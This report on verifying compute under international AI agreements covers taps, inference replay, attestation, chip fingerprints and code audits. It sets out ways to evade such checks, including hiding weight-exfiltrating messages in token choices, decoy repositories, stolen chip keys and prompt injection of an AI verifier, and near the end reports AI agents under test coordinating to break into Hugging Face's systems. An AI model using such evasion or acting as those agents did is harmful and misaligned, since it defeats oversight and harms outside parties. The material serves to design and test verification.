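The device designed by Cankaya and colleagues also doesn't record work whose results stay inside the data centre. They designed it to stop the developer from getting the results of undeclared work out, and it can't prevent the work itself. Instructions can enter hidden in ordinary-looking prompts or images, which the device doesn't rewrite. The machines could then run a forbidden job and keep the results until someone finds a way to remove them. If the useful result is a single yes or no, that person needs to get only one bit out.

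There will probably always be some ways to send out a few hidden bits. For example, a developer could encode information by cutting off an answer at a chosen point and blaming a hardware failure. From published failure rates, Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 accelerators. Each failure could carry up to 13 hidden bits, or roughly a kilobit a day in total, which is enough for a short message but far too little to copy a model.

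Signals can also bypass the cable as radio waves, through power lines or as heat. In laboratory tests, radio emissions from a computer's memory have carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres. Sending a two-terabyte checkpoint at that speed would take about 500 years. Cankaya's draft therefore aims to hold such channels below a few kilobits per second with jammers and filters, rather than eliminate them. Taps on a known site do not reveal activity at an undeclared one.

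Covert work inside the boundary takes up machine time, so the inspecting party can compare the declared work with what the machines could have done. The developer might respond by exaggerating the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to do this. The one it rates hardest to counter is submitting code that contains pointless calculations the developer never ran.

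### Bounding unexplained output

The largest hidden channel that Cankaya and colleagues found is in the model's answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so a developer could steer those choices to hide a message in otherwise normal text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues studied how attackers could smuggle out a model's weights this way in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). If the checker knows the random seed, it can predict almost every token by replaying the computation, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

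Almost is not quite enough at this scale. From these results, Cankaya and colleagues derive a residual channel of about 0.1 bits per token, compared with a maximum of about 17. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could still leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

That would be enough to exfiltrate a one-terabyte model in under three days. The calculation assumes the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer, but every other channel in their analysis is much slower. Exact replay would remove most of this channel's capacity.

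*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes that inspectors measure this quantity. All traffic passes through the inspecting party's device, which commits to it in encrypted form. The inspecting party then picks outputs at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts those outputs well.

A verifier can estimate how much information could have leaked by measuring how many bits in each sampled token the permitted computation doesn't explain. If the computation gives the actual token a probability *q*, that number is −log₂ *q*, which is about 0.015 bits for a probability of 99% and one bit for 50%. Multiplying the average over the sampled tokens by the number of tokens sent gives the estimate.

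The inspecting party doesn't have to guess which kind of cheating to look for, because the results of any undeclared job have to fit into the unexplained part. This limit is more useful when the unexplained part is smaller, and it doesn't cover jobs whose results never leave. The proposal offers three ways to recompute outputs without exposing secrets: the developer recomputes them in an enclosure that the inspecting party controls, the inspecting party recomputes them in an enclosure that the developer controls, or the developer supplies a cryptographic proof. The proposal also includes a plan for a prototype.

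### Why training is harder to tap

Taps work best when the machines inside the boundary send little data to those outside. During inference, a few hundred accelerators can hold a complete copy of the model and answer requests by themselves. In his cost study, Cankaya calculates that the answers from a common unit of 256 accelerators amount to about 0.77 gigabits per second, which a cheap network card could handle.

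In training, the accelerators split each batch of examples and must combine their results before the next step. If a run spans many such units, the links connecting one unit to the rest can carry up to 205 terabits per second. That is over 250,000 times the traffic from the unit's answers and is impractical to record in full.

One solution is to draw the boundary around the whole cluster. The earlier invented run's 10,000 accelerators would fill 39 of these units, and traffic between the units would stay inside the boundary. If the storage system were outside it, the training data would cross a tap on the way in, and each checkpoint would cross one on the way out. Sending a two-terabyte checkpoint every 2.4 hours averages only about 1.9 gigabits per second. The developer could then no longer log permitted data for interval 400 when the machines had read forbidden data, because the tap would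 have hashed what they read. But a larger boundary also encloses more machines that could run undeclared work, and more space to guard.

The alternative is to tap the fast links and record a random sample of their traffic. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every link out of a unit and using an optical switch to connect one splitter at a time to a recorder. Each captured block of training results is detailed enough to practically identify the step it came from, and the developer can't predict which blocks the recorder will catch. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would cost around $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

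Tapping the fast links raises several technical problems. Splitters divert 5–10% of the light, and some links have almost none to spare. Copper cables, which are common within racks, can't be split passively. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own chips in a single pod, so a large training run could finish without sending traffic through a tap placed between pods. Newer Nvidia systems can encrypt internal traffic with keys that even the operator can't read, in which case the developer couldn't explain a challenged hash.

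Training across several data centres complicates the boundary further. A reader commenting on Cankaya's draft asked whether the design would forbid such training, and suggested allowing it by monitoring every site involved and requiring the hashes of traffic leaving one site to match those of traffic entering another.

### Memory challenges

Taps record what moves between machines. Cankaya's draft adds memory challenges to find out what the machines hold. A probe requests the contents of randomly chosen memory locations from a machine and times the reply. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds. Fetching the same data from another server takes 1–2 microseconds, and reading it from even a very fast solid-state drive takes about three. A slow reply suggests the data wasn't where the developer said it was.

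A challenge can also show that a machine has no room for anything undeclared. The inspecting party fills the memory with random data, which the developer can't compress, and then asks for random pieces of it. By the same arithmetic as for false records, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of exposing a developer that has kept back 1% of the memory for a hidden model. The machines have to stop normal work while they are filled, which would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. The challenge shows only what was in memory at that moment.

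Researchers have tested related methods with a probe close to the memory, for example inside the same server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe elsewhere on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. The timing differences suggest that it could, if the network equipment adds little delay.

### Existing parts and estimated costs

Most of the components exist, but nobody has built the complete system. The cost estimates below cover materials but not guards, inspections or secure installation, which may well cost more.

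| Part | What exists | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and high-speed traffic recorders | Commercial products; the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to record its traffic | Under $10,000 per recorder |
| Devices that scrub hidden messages from traffic | A prototype on a programmable switch, which assumes that one party can be trusted to run it | Not given |
| Secure Gateway Device | A software simulation | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration |
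| Taps at the boundary of a site with 200,000 accelerators | A design | About $885,000, or 0.01% of the site's cost, even with 100 times the expected traffic |
| Taps on links inside the site | A design, with tests of the optics under way | 0.2–1.5% of the site's cost |
| Sealed environment with three parties' clusters | A design; simpler systems exist for nuclear warheads | Not given |
| Memory challenges | Early experiments | Not given |

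The simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, whereas the site in the storage estimate would send 320 gigabits per second. Existing hardware can hash traffic at the higher rate. No one has yet tested whether the combination would withstand a state trying to defeat it, and Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists to attack a working model. Stock exchanges are an encouraging comparison because traders also have reasons to hide what they do, but traders don't have a government's resources.

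### Signed answers from an outside source

A tap can also sign the hashes it sends. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove how much difference a signature can make, although they don't discuss data centres. They consider claims that depend on an oracle, which is an outside source of answers such as a laboratory test. For example, a company might want to convince a partner that its secret molecule passes certain tests without revealing the molecule. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

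They show that without signatures, no method can provide such proofs for every claim of this kind. Their counterexample is a table of random bits with *m* columns and 2ᵐ rows, which the oracle reveals one bit at a time. The claim is that at least one row is all zeros, and the secret is the position of that row.

If the table has no such row, a cheat can pick a row at random and behave exactly as an honest person would if that row were all zeros. The verifier can expose the cheat only by asking the oracle about that row. A verifier that reliably catches cheats must therefore also ask about the secret row when the other side is honest, and by then it has learned the secret. Similarly, a partner must have the molecule to send it to a laboratory.

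This problem is solved if the oracle, here the laboratory, signs each answer together with the question. The company can then collect the signed answers and prove that they support its claim, without the partner having to question the laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every such computation, assuming only secure hash functions. The partner must still trust the laboratory to sign only genuine answers and keep its key private.

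Applying this to AI agreements is an inference from the theorem. Traffic on a cable resembles an oracle's answer because the inspecting party can't work out from the developer's files what crossed the cable. If a tap signs its record at the moment of capture, the developer can later prove facts about the traffic without revealing the traffic itself.

That would matter most for the fallback plan in Cankaya's draft, which replaces the sealed environment with zero-knowledge proofs. Such proofs are still slow. He cites a system that took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In the sealed environment, the AI verifier can read the secret data directly, so the impossibility result isn't an obstacle. The verifier still needs a trustworthy signer, because a developer that obtained a tap's private key could sign false traffic records.

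## Tie records to machines and software with hardware attestation

Many recent processors can sign records themselves. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, which the chip uses to sign statements about the software it has loaded. If the accelerators in a training run signed their records this way, the inspecting party could check which program wrote a log and which machines it ran on. Signed records would also cover work whose results never pass through a network tap. The difficulty is that the inspected party owns the machines that hold the keys.

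### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, such as the enclave in the auditor-in-a-box. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a larger one, which joins an Intel processor to Nvidia accelerators. The protected part is a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. The accelerators start in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts data travelling between them and the processor.

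Remote attestation allows someone elsewhere to check what is running in such an environment.

1. As the machine starts, it hashes its software, beginning with the firmware that controls the hardware. These hashes are the measurements.
2. The inspecting party sends a nonce.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the measurements and the nonce. Its private key is never supposed to leave the hardware.
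4. The inspecting party checks the signature. It then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to a root certificate that the manufacturer has published, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The inspecting party compares the measurements with those of software it has approved.

In a machine with accelerators, the main processor and every accelerator each produce one attestation statement, and the inspecting party needs all of them.

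The measurements cover only what the machine loaded at launch, so they stay the same if an approved program later downloads and runs a script. The training code therefore has to be part of the measured software, or the measured software has to hash the code before running it. To interpret a measurement, the inspecting party also has to know which program produces it, so someone has to publish that program or its expected hash.

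### The verifier's machine and the training machines

Attesting the sealed environment lets both sides confirm which AI verifier is reading the files and which program limits what the verifier can release. It doesn't establish where the files came from, so a fully attested verifier can still approve a false log.

The machines that did the training have to sign a log to connect it to the training it describes. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes attestation in two data centres. The developer's own data centre produces signed commitments to its code, inputs and outputs as it works. A second data centre, in neutral territory, later receives the files, checks them against those commitments and runs the tests. The neutral site solves the problem of who holds the verifier's machine, but the training machines stay with the developer.

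### What a signed training record must contain

An ordinary attestation isn't tied to a particular job, so a developer could attach it to any log. But the signed statement has a small field for outside data, where software can add a hash of its own records. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes doing this for a model's answers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that most servers already have. The software collects the time, the device's identity, the software version, and hashes of the question, the answer and the model's weights, and the TPM signs the result. An auditor can then check the answer and the weights as well as the software.

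A training record needs more entries because it has to describe a process. The table lists the main ones and the deception each helps to prevent.

| Entry in the signed record | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|
| A fresh nonce or a recent public random value | Reuse an old record |
| The identity of every machine involved | Present one machine's work as another's |
| Measurements of the software | Run a modified program that writes false logs |
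| The job and interval number | Attach the record to a different run |
| Hashes of the training code, settings and seeds | Describe a different training method |
| Hashes of the data batches, in order | Name permitted data in place of forbidden data |
| Hashes of the starting and finishing weights | Hand over a different model |
| A hash of the log | Edit the log later |
| A hash of the previous record | Leave out an interval |

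The weight hashes also have to join up from one interval to the next, as in the scheme by Su and colleagues.

The chip signs whatever the measured software gives it, without checking any of these entries. A program that hashed one data file and trained on another would get a valid signature, so the same measured code has to hash each batch and pass it to the training step. Somebody still has to read that code to confirm that it does.

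A record could also include how much computing the job used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations. It rates them as the cheapest way to meter computing but the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

Harack and colleagues suggest giving each job its own temporary encryption keys. The verifier may need a key to read recorded network traffic, and the developer can reveal that job's key without exposing the permanent key in the chip.

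The number of records is manageable. If the invented run's 10,000 accelerators are installed eight to a server, there are 1,250 servers. One record per server for each of 1,000 intervals makes 1.25 million records, and the developer can combine each interval's records into a Merkle tree.

### Training certificates so far

Researchers have built signed certificates of this kind for small jobs. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, used TPMs to link a model's weights to the code, data and amount of computing used to produce them. Their prototype, AICert, covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It required publicly available data and Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited it.

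In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) extended the idea to a model's whole history. Each stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model, produces a signed record that includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. Someone who receives the model can trace it back through training to the original dataset. Using Atlas added less than 8% to training time when they fine-tuned two kinds of small language model on Intel hardware. They left training across several machines to future work and noted that support for attesting accelerators was still a problem. They excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware had no known flaws.

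Some companies sell similar tools. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison says ordinary attestation proves the environment but not what was computed there. Her company, EQTY Lab, worked with Intel and Nvidia on software that adds proof of the computation. She says this adds 10% to the cost of the computing.

Liu and Sharma designed certificates that don't need a special chip. Their software hides its signing key in a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's machine. A government that wanted to forge a certificate could spend as long as it liked searching that program for the key.

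### Snapshots of the weights on a chip

A certificate describes a declared job, but the same accelerator could do other work between jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a secure processor that takes snapshots of an accelerator's memory. Inspectors would compare the snapshots with a registry in which the developer declares all its work, including its training transcripts. A snapshot with weights from no declared run would be evidence of hidden work. A regulator could enforce the scheme by licensing each accelerator for a limited period and renewing the licence only if the snapshots matched the registry.

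Snapshots don't have to be frequent. Suppose each accelerator in the invented run takes one a day, at a random moment. That makes a million snapshots in 100 days. If a hidden job used 0.1% of the machines' time, about 1,000 of those snapshots would contain it, and inspectors would need to examine only 3,000 of the million, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

Interpreting a snapshot is harder than taking one. In a large run, each accelerator holds only a slice of the weights, mixed with temporary results, so the developer has to declare how it divided the model. Most snapshots will fall between two checkpoints, so the inspectors will need replay to work out what the weights should have been. The secure processor also has to read the memory directly, because software on the accelerator could otherwise supply a false copy.

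Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that processors of this kind would take two to five years to develop. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. That version would put the secure processor next to an existing accelerator, inside an enclosure that destroys the accelerator if someone tampers with it.

### Attestation across many accelerators

When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's confidential mode worked only on single accelerators. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested it on a newer server with eight B300 accelerators. The server's owner can divide these into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Two accelerators in a protected group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. Groups of four started correctly and passed attestation, but Yin and Wang didn't run a computing job on them, and a software fault prevented a full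 test of all eight.

A user of such a group can verify the main processor, the accelerators and their confidential mode, but not the program that sets up the connections between accelerators or the tables that determine where their traffic can go. The server's owner controls both the program and the tables. This gap is modest for a cloud customer, who has already chosen the provider, but it matters more in an AI agreement, where the owner is the party under inspection.

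Speed is less of a concern. Arithmetic on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal rate in confidential mode. Answering users' requests was 13–27% slower, mainly because data moved slowly between the processor and the accelerators. Yin and Wang measured that transfer rate at about 12 gigabytes per second. Each of the invented run's 1,250 servers would save 1.6 gigabytes of a two-terabyte checkpoint, which would take about 0.13 seconds at that rate. Yin and Wang didn't test traffic between servers, which matters much more in training.

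Nvidia says its latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors. The invented run would still need 139 such racks. In a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, listed binding separate components into a single trusted system among the remaining problems. An inspecting party that receives 72 valid statements has to know that they come from the same rack, because in a relay attack a genuine chip somewhere else answers on behalf of the machine doing the work.

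### When the owner holds the machine

Companies designed confidential computing to protect cloud customers from other customers, hackers and dishonest employees. A cloud provider has little reason to take its own servers apart, but a state that is breaking an agreement has a strong reason to, and it can spend months doing so in private, in its best laboratories. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia doesn't design its confidential mode to withstand advanced physical attacks.

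Physical attacks published since 2025 show that this is a practical problem. Some recovered attestation keys from the kinds of processors that data centres use. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that approved software is running, and the statement will pass every check in the list above. The manufacturer can cancel a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. A machine's signature is therefore weak evidence when the owner is a capable state with sole possession of the machine, however good the cryptography.

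*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such hardware should be judged by whether it reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip will be completely tamper-proof. Harack and colleagues combine attestation with inspections and surveillance like those proposed for taps. They also have each machine answer a new cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so the owner can't take it to a laboratory without a noticeable gap in its answers.

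These challenges don't help if the owner copied the key before the inspectors arrived. Accelerators already in use when an agreement began would be harder to trust than new ones that inspectors had followed from the factory.

### Fingerprints of individual chips

A stored key is data, so a thief can copy it. Small manufacturing differences are part of the chip, so they may provide a second form of identification that is harder to move to another machine.

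*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) measured such differences by making an accelerator's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called the seed sets the units' delays, so each new seed produces a different fingerprint and the owner can't reuse an old reply. Inspectors would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before its sale, then later ask for the fingerprint for one of those seeds.

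They tested 24 Nvidia H200 accelerators, running the program ten times with each of two seeds on every accelerator, for 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the register and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

A sample of 24 chips is small for this purpose. At 98.8% accuracy, one round of tests would misidentify about 120 of the invented run's 10,000 accelerators, and mix-ups become more likely as the register grows. The test also always picked the closest match among the registered chips, so it didn't measure how well the method rejects an unregistered chip. Tee and Happel haven't yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, or whether a cheater could simulate them.

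Their main aim was to locate chips by timing the chips' replies, since no signal travels faster than light. Each fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. An owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used memory delays to examine five rented accelerators. One chip's delay pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. Their program also told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different models with different numbers of processing units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this doesn't show the method can tell apart two chips of the same model.

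A fingerprint can't replace a key, because it identifies a chip without showing what software the chip is running. But it could make a stolen key less useful. If the inspecting party asked for a fingerprint with each signed statement, a cheat would need both the key and live access to the registered chip.

### Whether rival states could trust the same chip

Attestation relies on the manufacturer's root certificate, which creates a political problem even if nobody has tampered with the chip. Chinese inspectors using attestation to check Nvidia accelerators in the United States would have to trust an American company not to certify false keys for an American developer. American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in China. The inspected state would also have reason to worry that a verification chip from its rival might contain a hidden way to leak secrets.

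Harack and colleagues accept that neither side could settle this by examining finished chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and imaging them all destroys the chip. No known method can prove that two chips are identical, so a state that took dozens apart could still be wrong about the ones in use. Random sampling would expose a scheme that needed many altered chips, but it would probably miss a single altered chip, which might be enough to reveal everything inside a secure area.

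They propose that the two states build or inspect the critical hardware together. Inspectors can image simpler chips from older factories, and the two states could run the production line jointly. The states could also publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. American and Soviet technical teams cooperated on nuclear verification in a similar way during the Cold War. Chips from older factories can handle sensors or simple monitoring but would be far too slow to train a large model. Joint production of the most advanced chips would expose the trade secrets of companies such as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

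Scher and Thiergart's add-on processor would reduce what the two sides have to agree on. Both would still have to trust the same small processor and its enclosure, but that processor would be much simpler than the accelerator, which they could leave as it is.

Cankaya's tap designs don't need one, because each side relies only on its own processors. Separate devices could also arrive sooner than new accelerator features. Harack and colleagues estimate that developing and installing such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while redesigned accelerators would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. But taps are hard to use among closely connected accelerators. Attestation can work there, and many leading accelerators already support it.

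The choice depends partly on what an agreement restricts. If it restricts which data may enter a cluster or which models may leave it, taps at the boundary could supply most of the evidence. Checking a rule about what happens inside the cluster requires evidence from the machines themselves, so it is hard to avoid having to trust the chips.

Harack and colleagues describe both approaches and suggest that states could run them in parallel, with separate sources of trust. If a developer used a stolen chip key to sign a false record that interval 400 used permitted data, the tap's hashes would contradict it, and the inspecting party could discover this without trusting the chip.

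## Check that the code shown is the code that ran

An attested training record identifies a program by its hash, but a hash does not show what the program does. The AI verifier has to read the source code to learn that, and the developer chooses which source code to supply. A developer with something to hide could supply a decoy repository, such as an old version of the real code, a copy with one part missing, or a project written for the inspection.

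### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system in which an AI verifier reads a private repository and answers questions about it. An audit has four steps.

1. The developer hashes every file in the repository, lists each filename with its hash, signs the list and sends it to the AI verifier.
2. The inspecting party uses a model of its own to break a broad question, such as whether the code implements a certain system, into narrow ones. It sends these one at a time.
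3. The AI verifier looks for each answer by listing, searching and reading files through an interface that the developer runs. It hashes every file it receives and stops the audit if the hash isn't the one on the list.
4. It answers true, false, unsure or error, with no explanation. A choice between four answers carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions releases at most 80.

A hash chain records what the AI verifier read. After each request *q* and reply *a*, both sides update a running value:

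Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ).

The starting value, H₀, combines the hash of the file list with a signed ticket containing a nonce, the time and the limits on questions. Both sides sign the running value each time they communicate, so the developer can't change a file after seeing some of the questions, or later deny having supplied it. Rowstron modelled the protocol in two formal verification tools and confirmed that the inspecting party accepts a result only if the chain includes everything the model read, even if the developer offers conflicting versions of a file.

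The chain preserves evidence of prompt injection, because the hash of the file with the planted text is on a list that the developer signed, but it doesn't prevent the injection. Rowstron expects the threat of legal action to deter such attempts. But the inspecting party sees neither the files nor the model's reasoning, which only the developer can decrypt, and rival states may have no court that could order the release of either.

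The list also covers only the files the developer chose to put in the repository, so every hash will match even if the repository is a decoy.

### The test on 21 research repositories

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer-science papers with public code, treating the code as private. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered the questions, and each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. Rowstron then repeated the audits, pairing each repository with a randomly chosen wrong paper.

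| Question | With the matching paper | With a random other paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |

A coding tool with full access to the papers and code agreed with all the answers in the middle column. Two of the exceptions in that column were real cases of the wrong code. The repository for a system called StreamBox contained the project's name but none of its main components. According to the Sarathi-Serve paper, the experiments were in a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, which the audited copy didn't include. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive, but an inspecting party that received only the answer "false" couldn't have distinguished these cases from concealment.

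The test measures how well a model reads code, but not how well it detects a decoy. A random paper usually describes a completely different system, so the mismatch is easy to see, whereas someone preparing a decoy would write the code to fit the description.

Some of the answers from Rowstron's system suggest that a decoy could do well. The system judged that the StreamBox code seemed complete and tested, although the coding tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. In an audit of Rowstron's own code, it accepted that the paper's results came from the code partly because the repository contained data files with the same figures, though anyone can type figures into a file.

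The remaining questions, on completeness, code quality and cryptography, concerned only the code. Changing the paper shouldn't have affected the answers, but about 30% of them changed. Rowstron attributes this to borderline cases. An inspecting party could reduce the problem by asking narrow factual questions several times each.

Rowstron also emulated the trusted hardware and its attestation, because the test computer's processor didn't support them. The model ran on Google's servers, outside any enclave, so an audit of private code would have exposed parts of that code to Google.

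The system did detect one subtle discrepancy. An early draft of Rowstron's paper described limits on the number of questions, but the code didn't yet enforce them, and the audit reported that they were missing. This kind of check is useful when a developer has declared what its training code does, but it doesn't show whether that code did the training.

### Linking source code to a running job

To establish that the code shown is the code that ran, the inspecting party needs an unbroken link from the source code to the program the machines loaded. The link has four parts.

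**Signed commits.** The developer's version-control system saves each code change as a commit and links the commits in a hash chain. The developer signs its commits and includes the latest commit's hash in the roots it regularly sends to the inspecting party. The programmer's own computer sets the date on a commit, so the root's arrival time is better evidence of when the code existed.

**Reproducible builds.** A build turns source code into the program that a machine runs. It is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce the same program, bit for bit. A fixed routine in the sealed environment can then rebuild the program from the committed source and hash the result. Ordinary builds often differ slightly, for example because the tools insert the current time, so the developer has to remove these differences first. Both sides also have to accept the compiler, which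 translates the source into the program, because a doctored compiler can add behaviour that isn't in the source.

Before using a program on the cluster, the developer enters its measurement in a public, append-only log like the ones used for website certificates. The source code can stay secret, but the log prevents the developer from later claiming that a different version was in use.

When a job starts, the inspecting party checks that the attested measurement matches both the log and the measurement of the rebuilt program.

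If all of these agree, the AI verifier is reading the source of the program that the machines loaded, because decoy code would compile to a program with a different measurement. A developer with a stolen chip key could still forge the match.

Suppose the developer of the invented run changed its training code 12 times in 100 days. The program would have 13 versions, and each of the 1.25 million signed records would have to contain the measurement of one of them. A simple script could check every record. The AI verifier would read the first version in full and then the 12 sets of changes. If the records for interval 400 contained a measurement that matched none of these versions, the developer would fail the check unless it produced source code that builds into a program with that measurement.

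This check is harder for training software. Much of that software is Python, which runs straight from the source text, so the measurement has to cover every script and library as well as the compiled parts. Some frameworks also generate new accelerator code while the job runs, after the hardware has taken its measurement. A single line in a settings file can point the same program to a different dataset, so the inspecting party also needs the settings and data hashes in the signed record.

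### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses much of this method to protect its customers' privacy. Its Private Cloud Compute servers run AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, these servers can run only code that Apple has signed, and they can't load or generate more code later. Apple publishes the measurements of all this code in an append-only log. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurements match the log can read it.

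Apple promises to publish every production version of the compiled software within 90 days of logging it, along with tools for running it on a Mac. It releases the source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Outside researchers can therefore confirm that the published software is what the servers run, but they have to work out much of its behaviour from compiled code. An AI verifier in a sealed environment could read all the source code and rebuild the software without anyone publishing either. The verifier would also need access sooner, since a 90-day wait would cover most of the invented run.

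Apple's openness has helped uncover at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used Apple's tools to find it in the program that sets up each server, and that Apple paid a $150,000 reward. A matching measurement would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in Apple's own software. A match identifies the program but does not show that it is sound or that anything checks its configuration.

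In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia accelerators and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extra protections for these machines. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak customers' data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest manufacturer couldn't forge it. This arrangement is close to what rival states would need, although the companies Apple names are all American. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview and publish more technical details later in the year.

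Software measurements don't show whether Apple prepared the servers properly. Ernst & Young examines Apple's procedures for doing so, and Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year to April 2026. Apple has released four of these reports, for periods ending three months apart.

Two features of the service would be difficult to copy in an AI agreement. A phone can withhold its data until the measurements match, but a developer needs nothing from the inspecting party to start a training job, so the inspecting party might discover a mismatch only after the job had begun. Apple also removed remote access and debugging tools from its servers, and researchers developing a new model would find it hard to work without them.

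### Consistency checks and cheap code

Many older machines can't attest to the software they load, and some builds aren't reproducible. In those cases the inspecting party has to rely more on indirect evidence. Real software development leaves traces in several places, and the AI verifier can compare these traces with the code and with each other.

| Record | What the AI verifier would expect to find |
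|---|---|
| Commit history | Changes that build on each other, including failed attempts and corrections |
| Build records | A build for each version that ran, with a date before its first launch |
| Issue tracker | Reports of faults that existed in the code at the time, followed by fixes |
| Dependencies | Outside libraries in versions that were available on the stated dates |

If a commit dated March uses a library function first released in June, either the date or the code is wrong. The explanation may be innocent, because programmers sometimes reorganise old commits or move projects between systems.

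Agreement between the records is much weaker evidence, and AI has weakened it further. Inventing years of commits, bug reports and review comments used to take a lot of skilled work. Coding models can now produce this material with little human effort and check it for contradictions before an inspector sees it.

As an invented example, suppose genuine repositories pass a set of consistency checks 95% of the time and forged ones pass 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a repository is genuine by 95/10, or 9.5. If AI tools help forged ones pass 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 95/80, or about 1.2, which would barely change an inspector's opinion.

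AI also changes what genuine repositories look like. If models write most of the code, the history may contain very large commits, uniform comments and little discussion between people. An AI verifier that treated these as signs of forgery would raise many false alarms.

Early commitment protects code less than it protects weights. The developer could maintain a decoy repository without a second cluster, perhaps with only a few coding agents writing new commits each day before the next root is due.

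The checks that remain useful compare the code with something the developer didn't write or can't easily fake, such as public release dates or launch measurements. The inspecting party can also run the code. Rowstron suggests letting the AI verifier do this in a protected environment, which would immediately expose code that is only an empty skeleton. A working decoy would still have to turn one committed checkpoint into the next when given the recorded data, which code that didn't do the training is unlikely to do.

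### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An evaluator working inside the company can start from a running job instead of the repository. They could choose a job on the cluster, ask an engineer to open its code, and trace that code back to a commit. Decoy code that no job uses would never come up. The evaluator can also question staff informally during this process.

METR's work with AI companies in 2026 had other aims, but it gives an idea of how much access they will allow. According to METR (2026), it placed a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses in some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, but none that seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. An evaluator with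 this kind of access can check a company's description of its systems against the systems themselves.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company could remove its private information from the public report, or withdraw without anyone announcing it. An inspecting party couldn't accept those terms, because a developer that was breaking an agreement would withdraw.

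A third case shows what an evaluator can miss on a first visit. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request copies.

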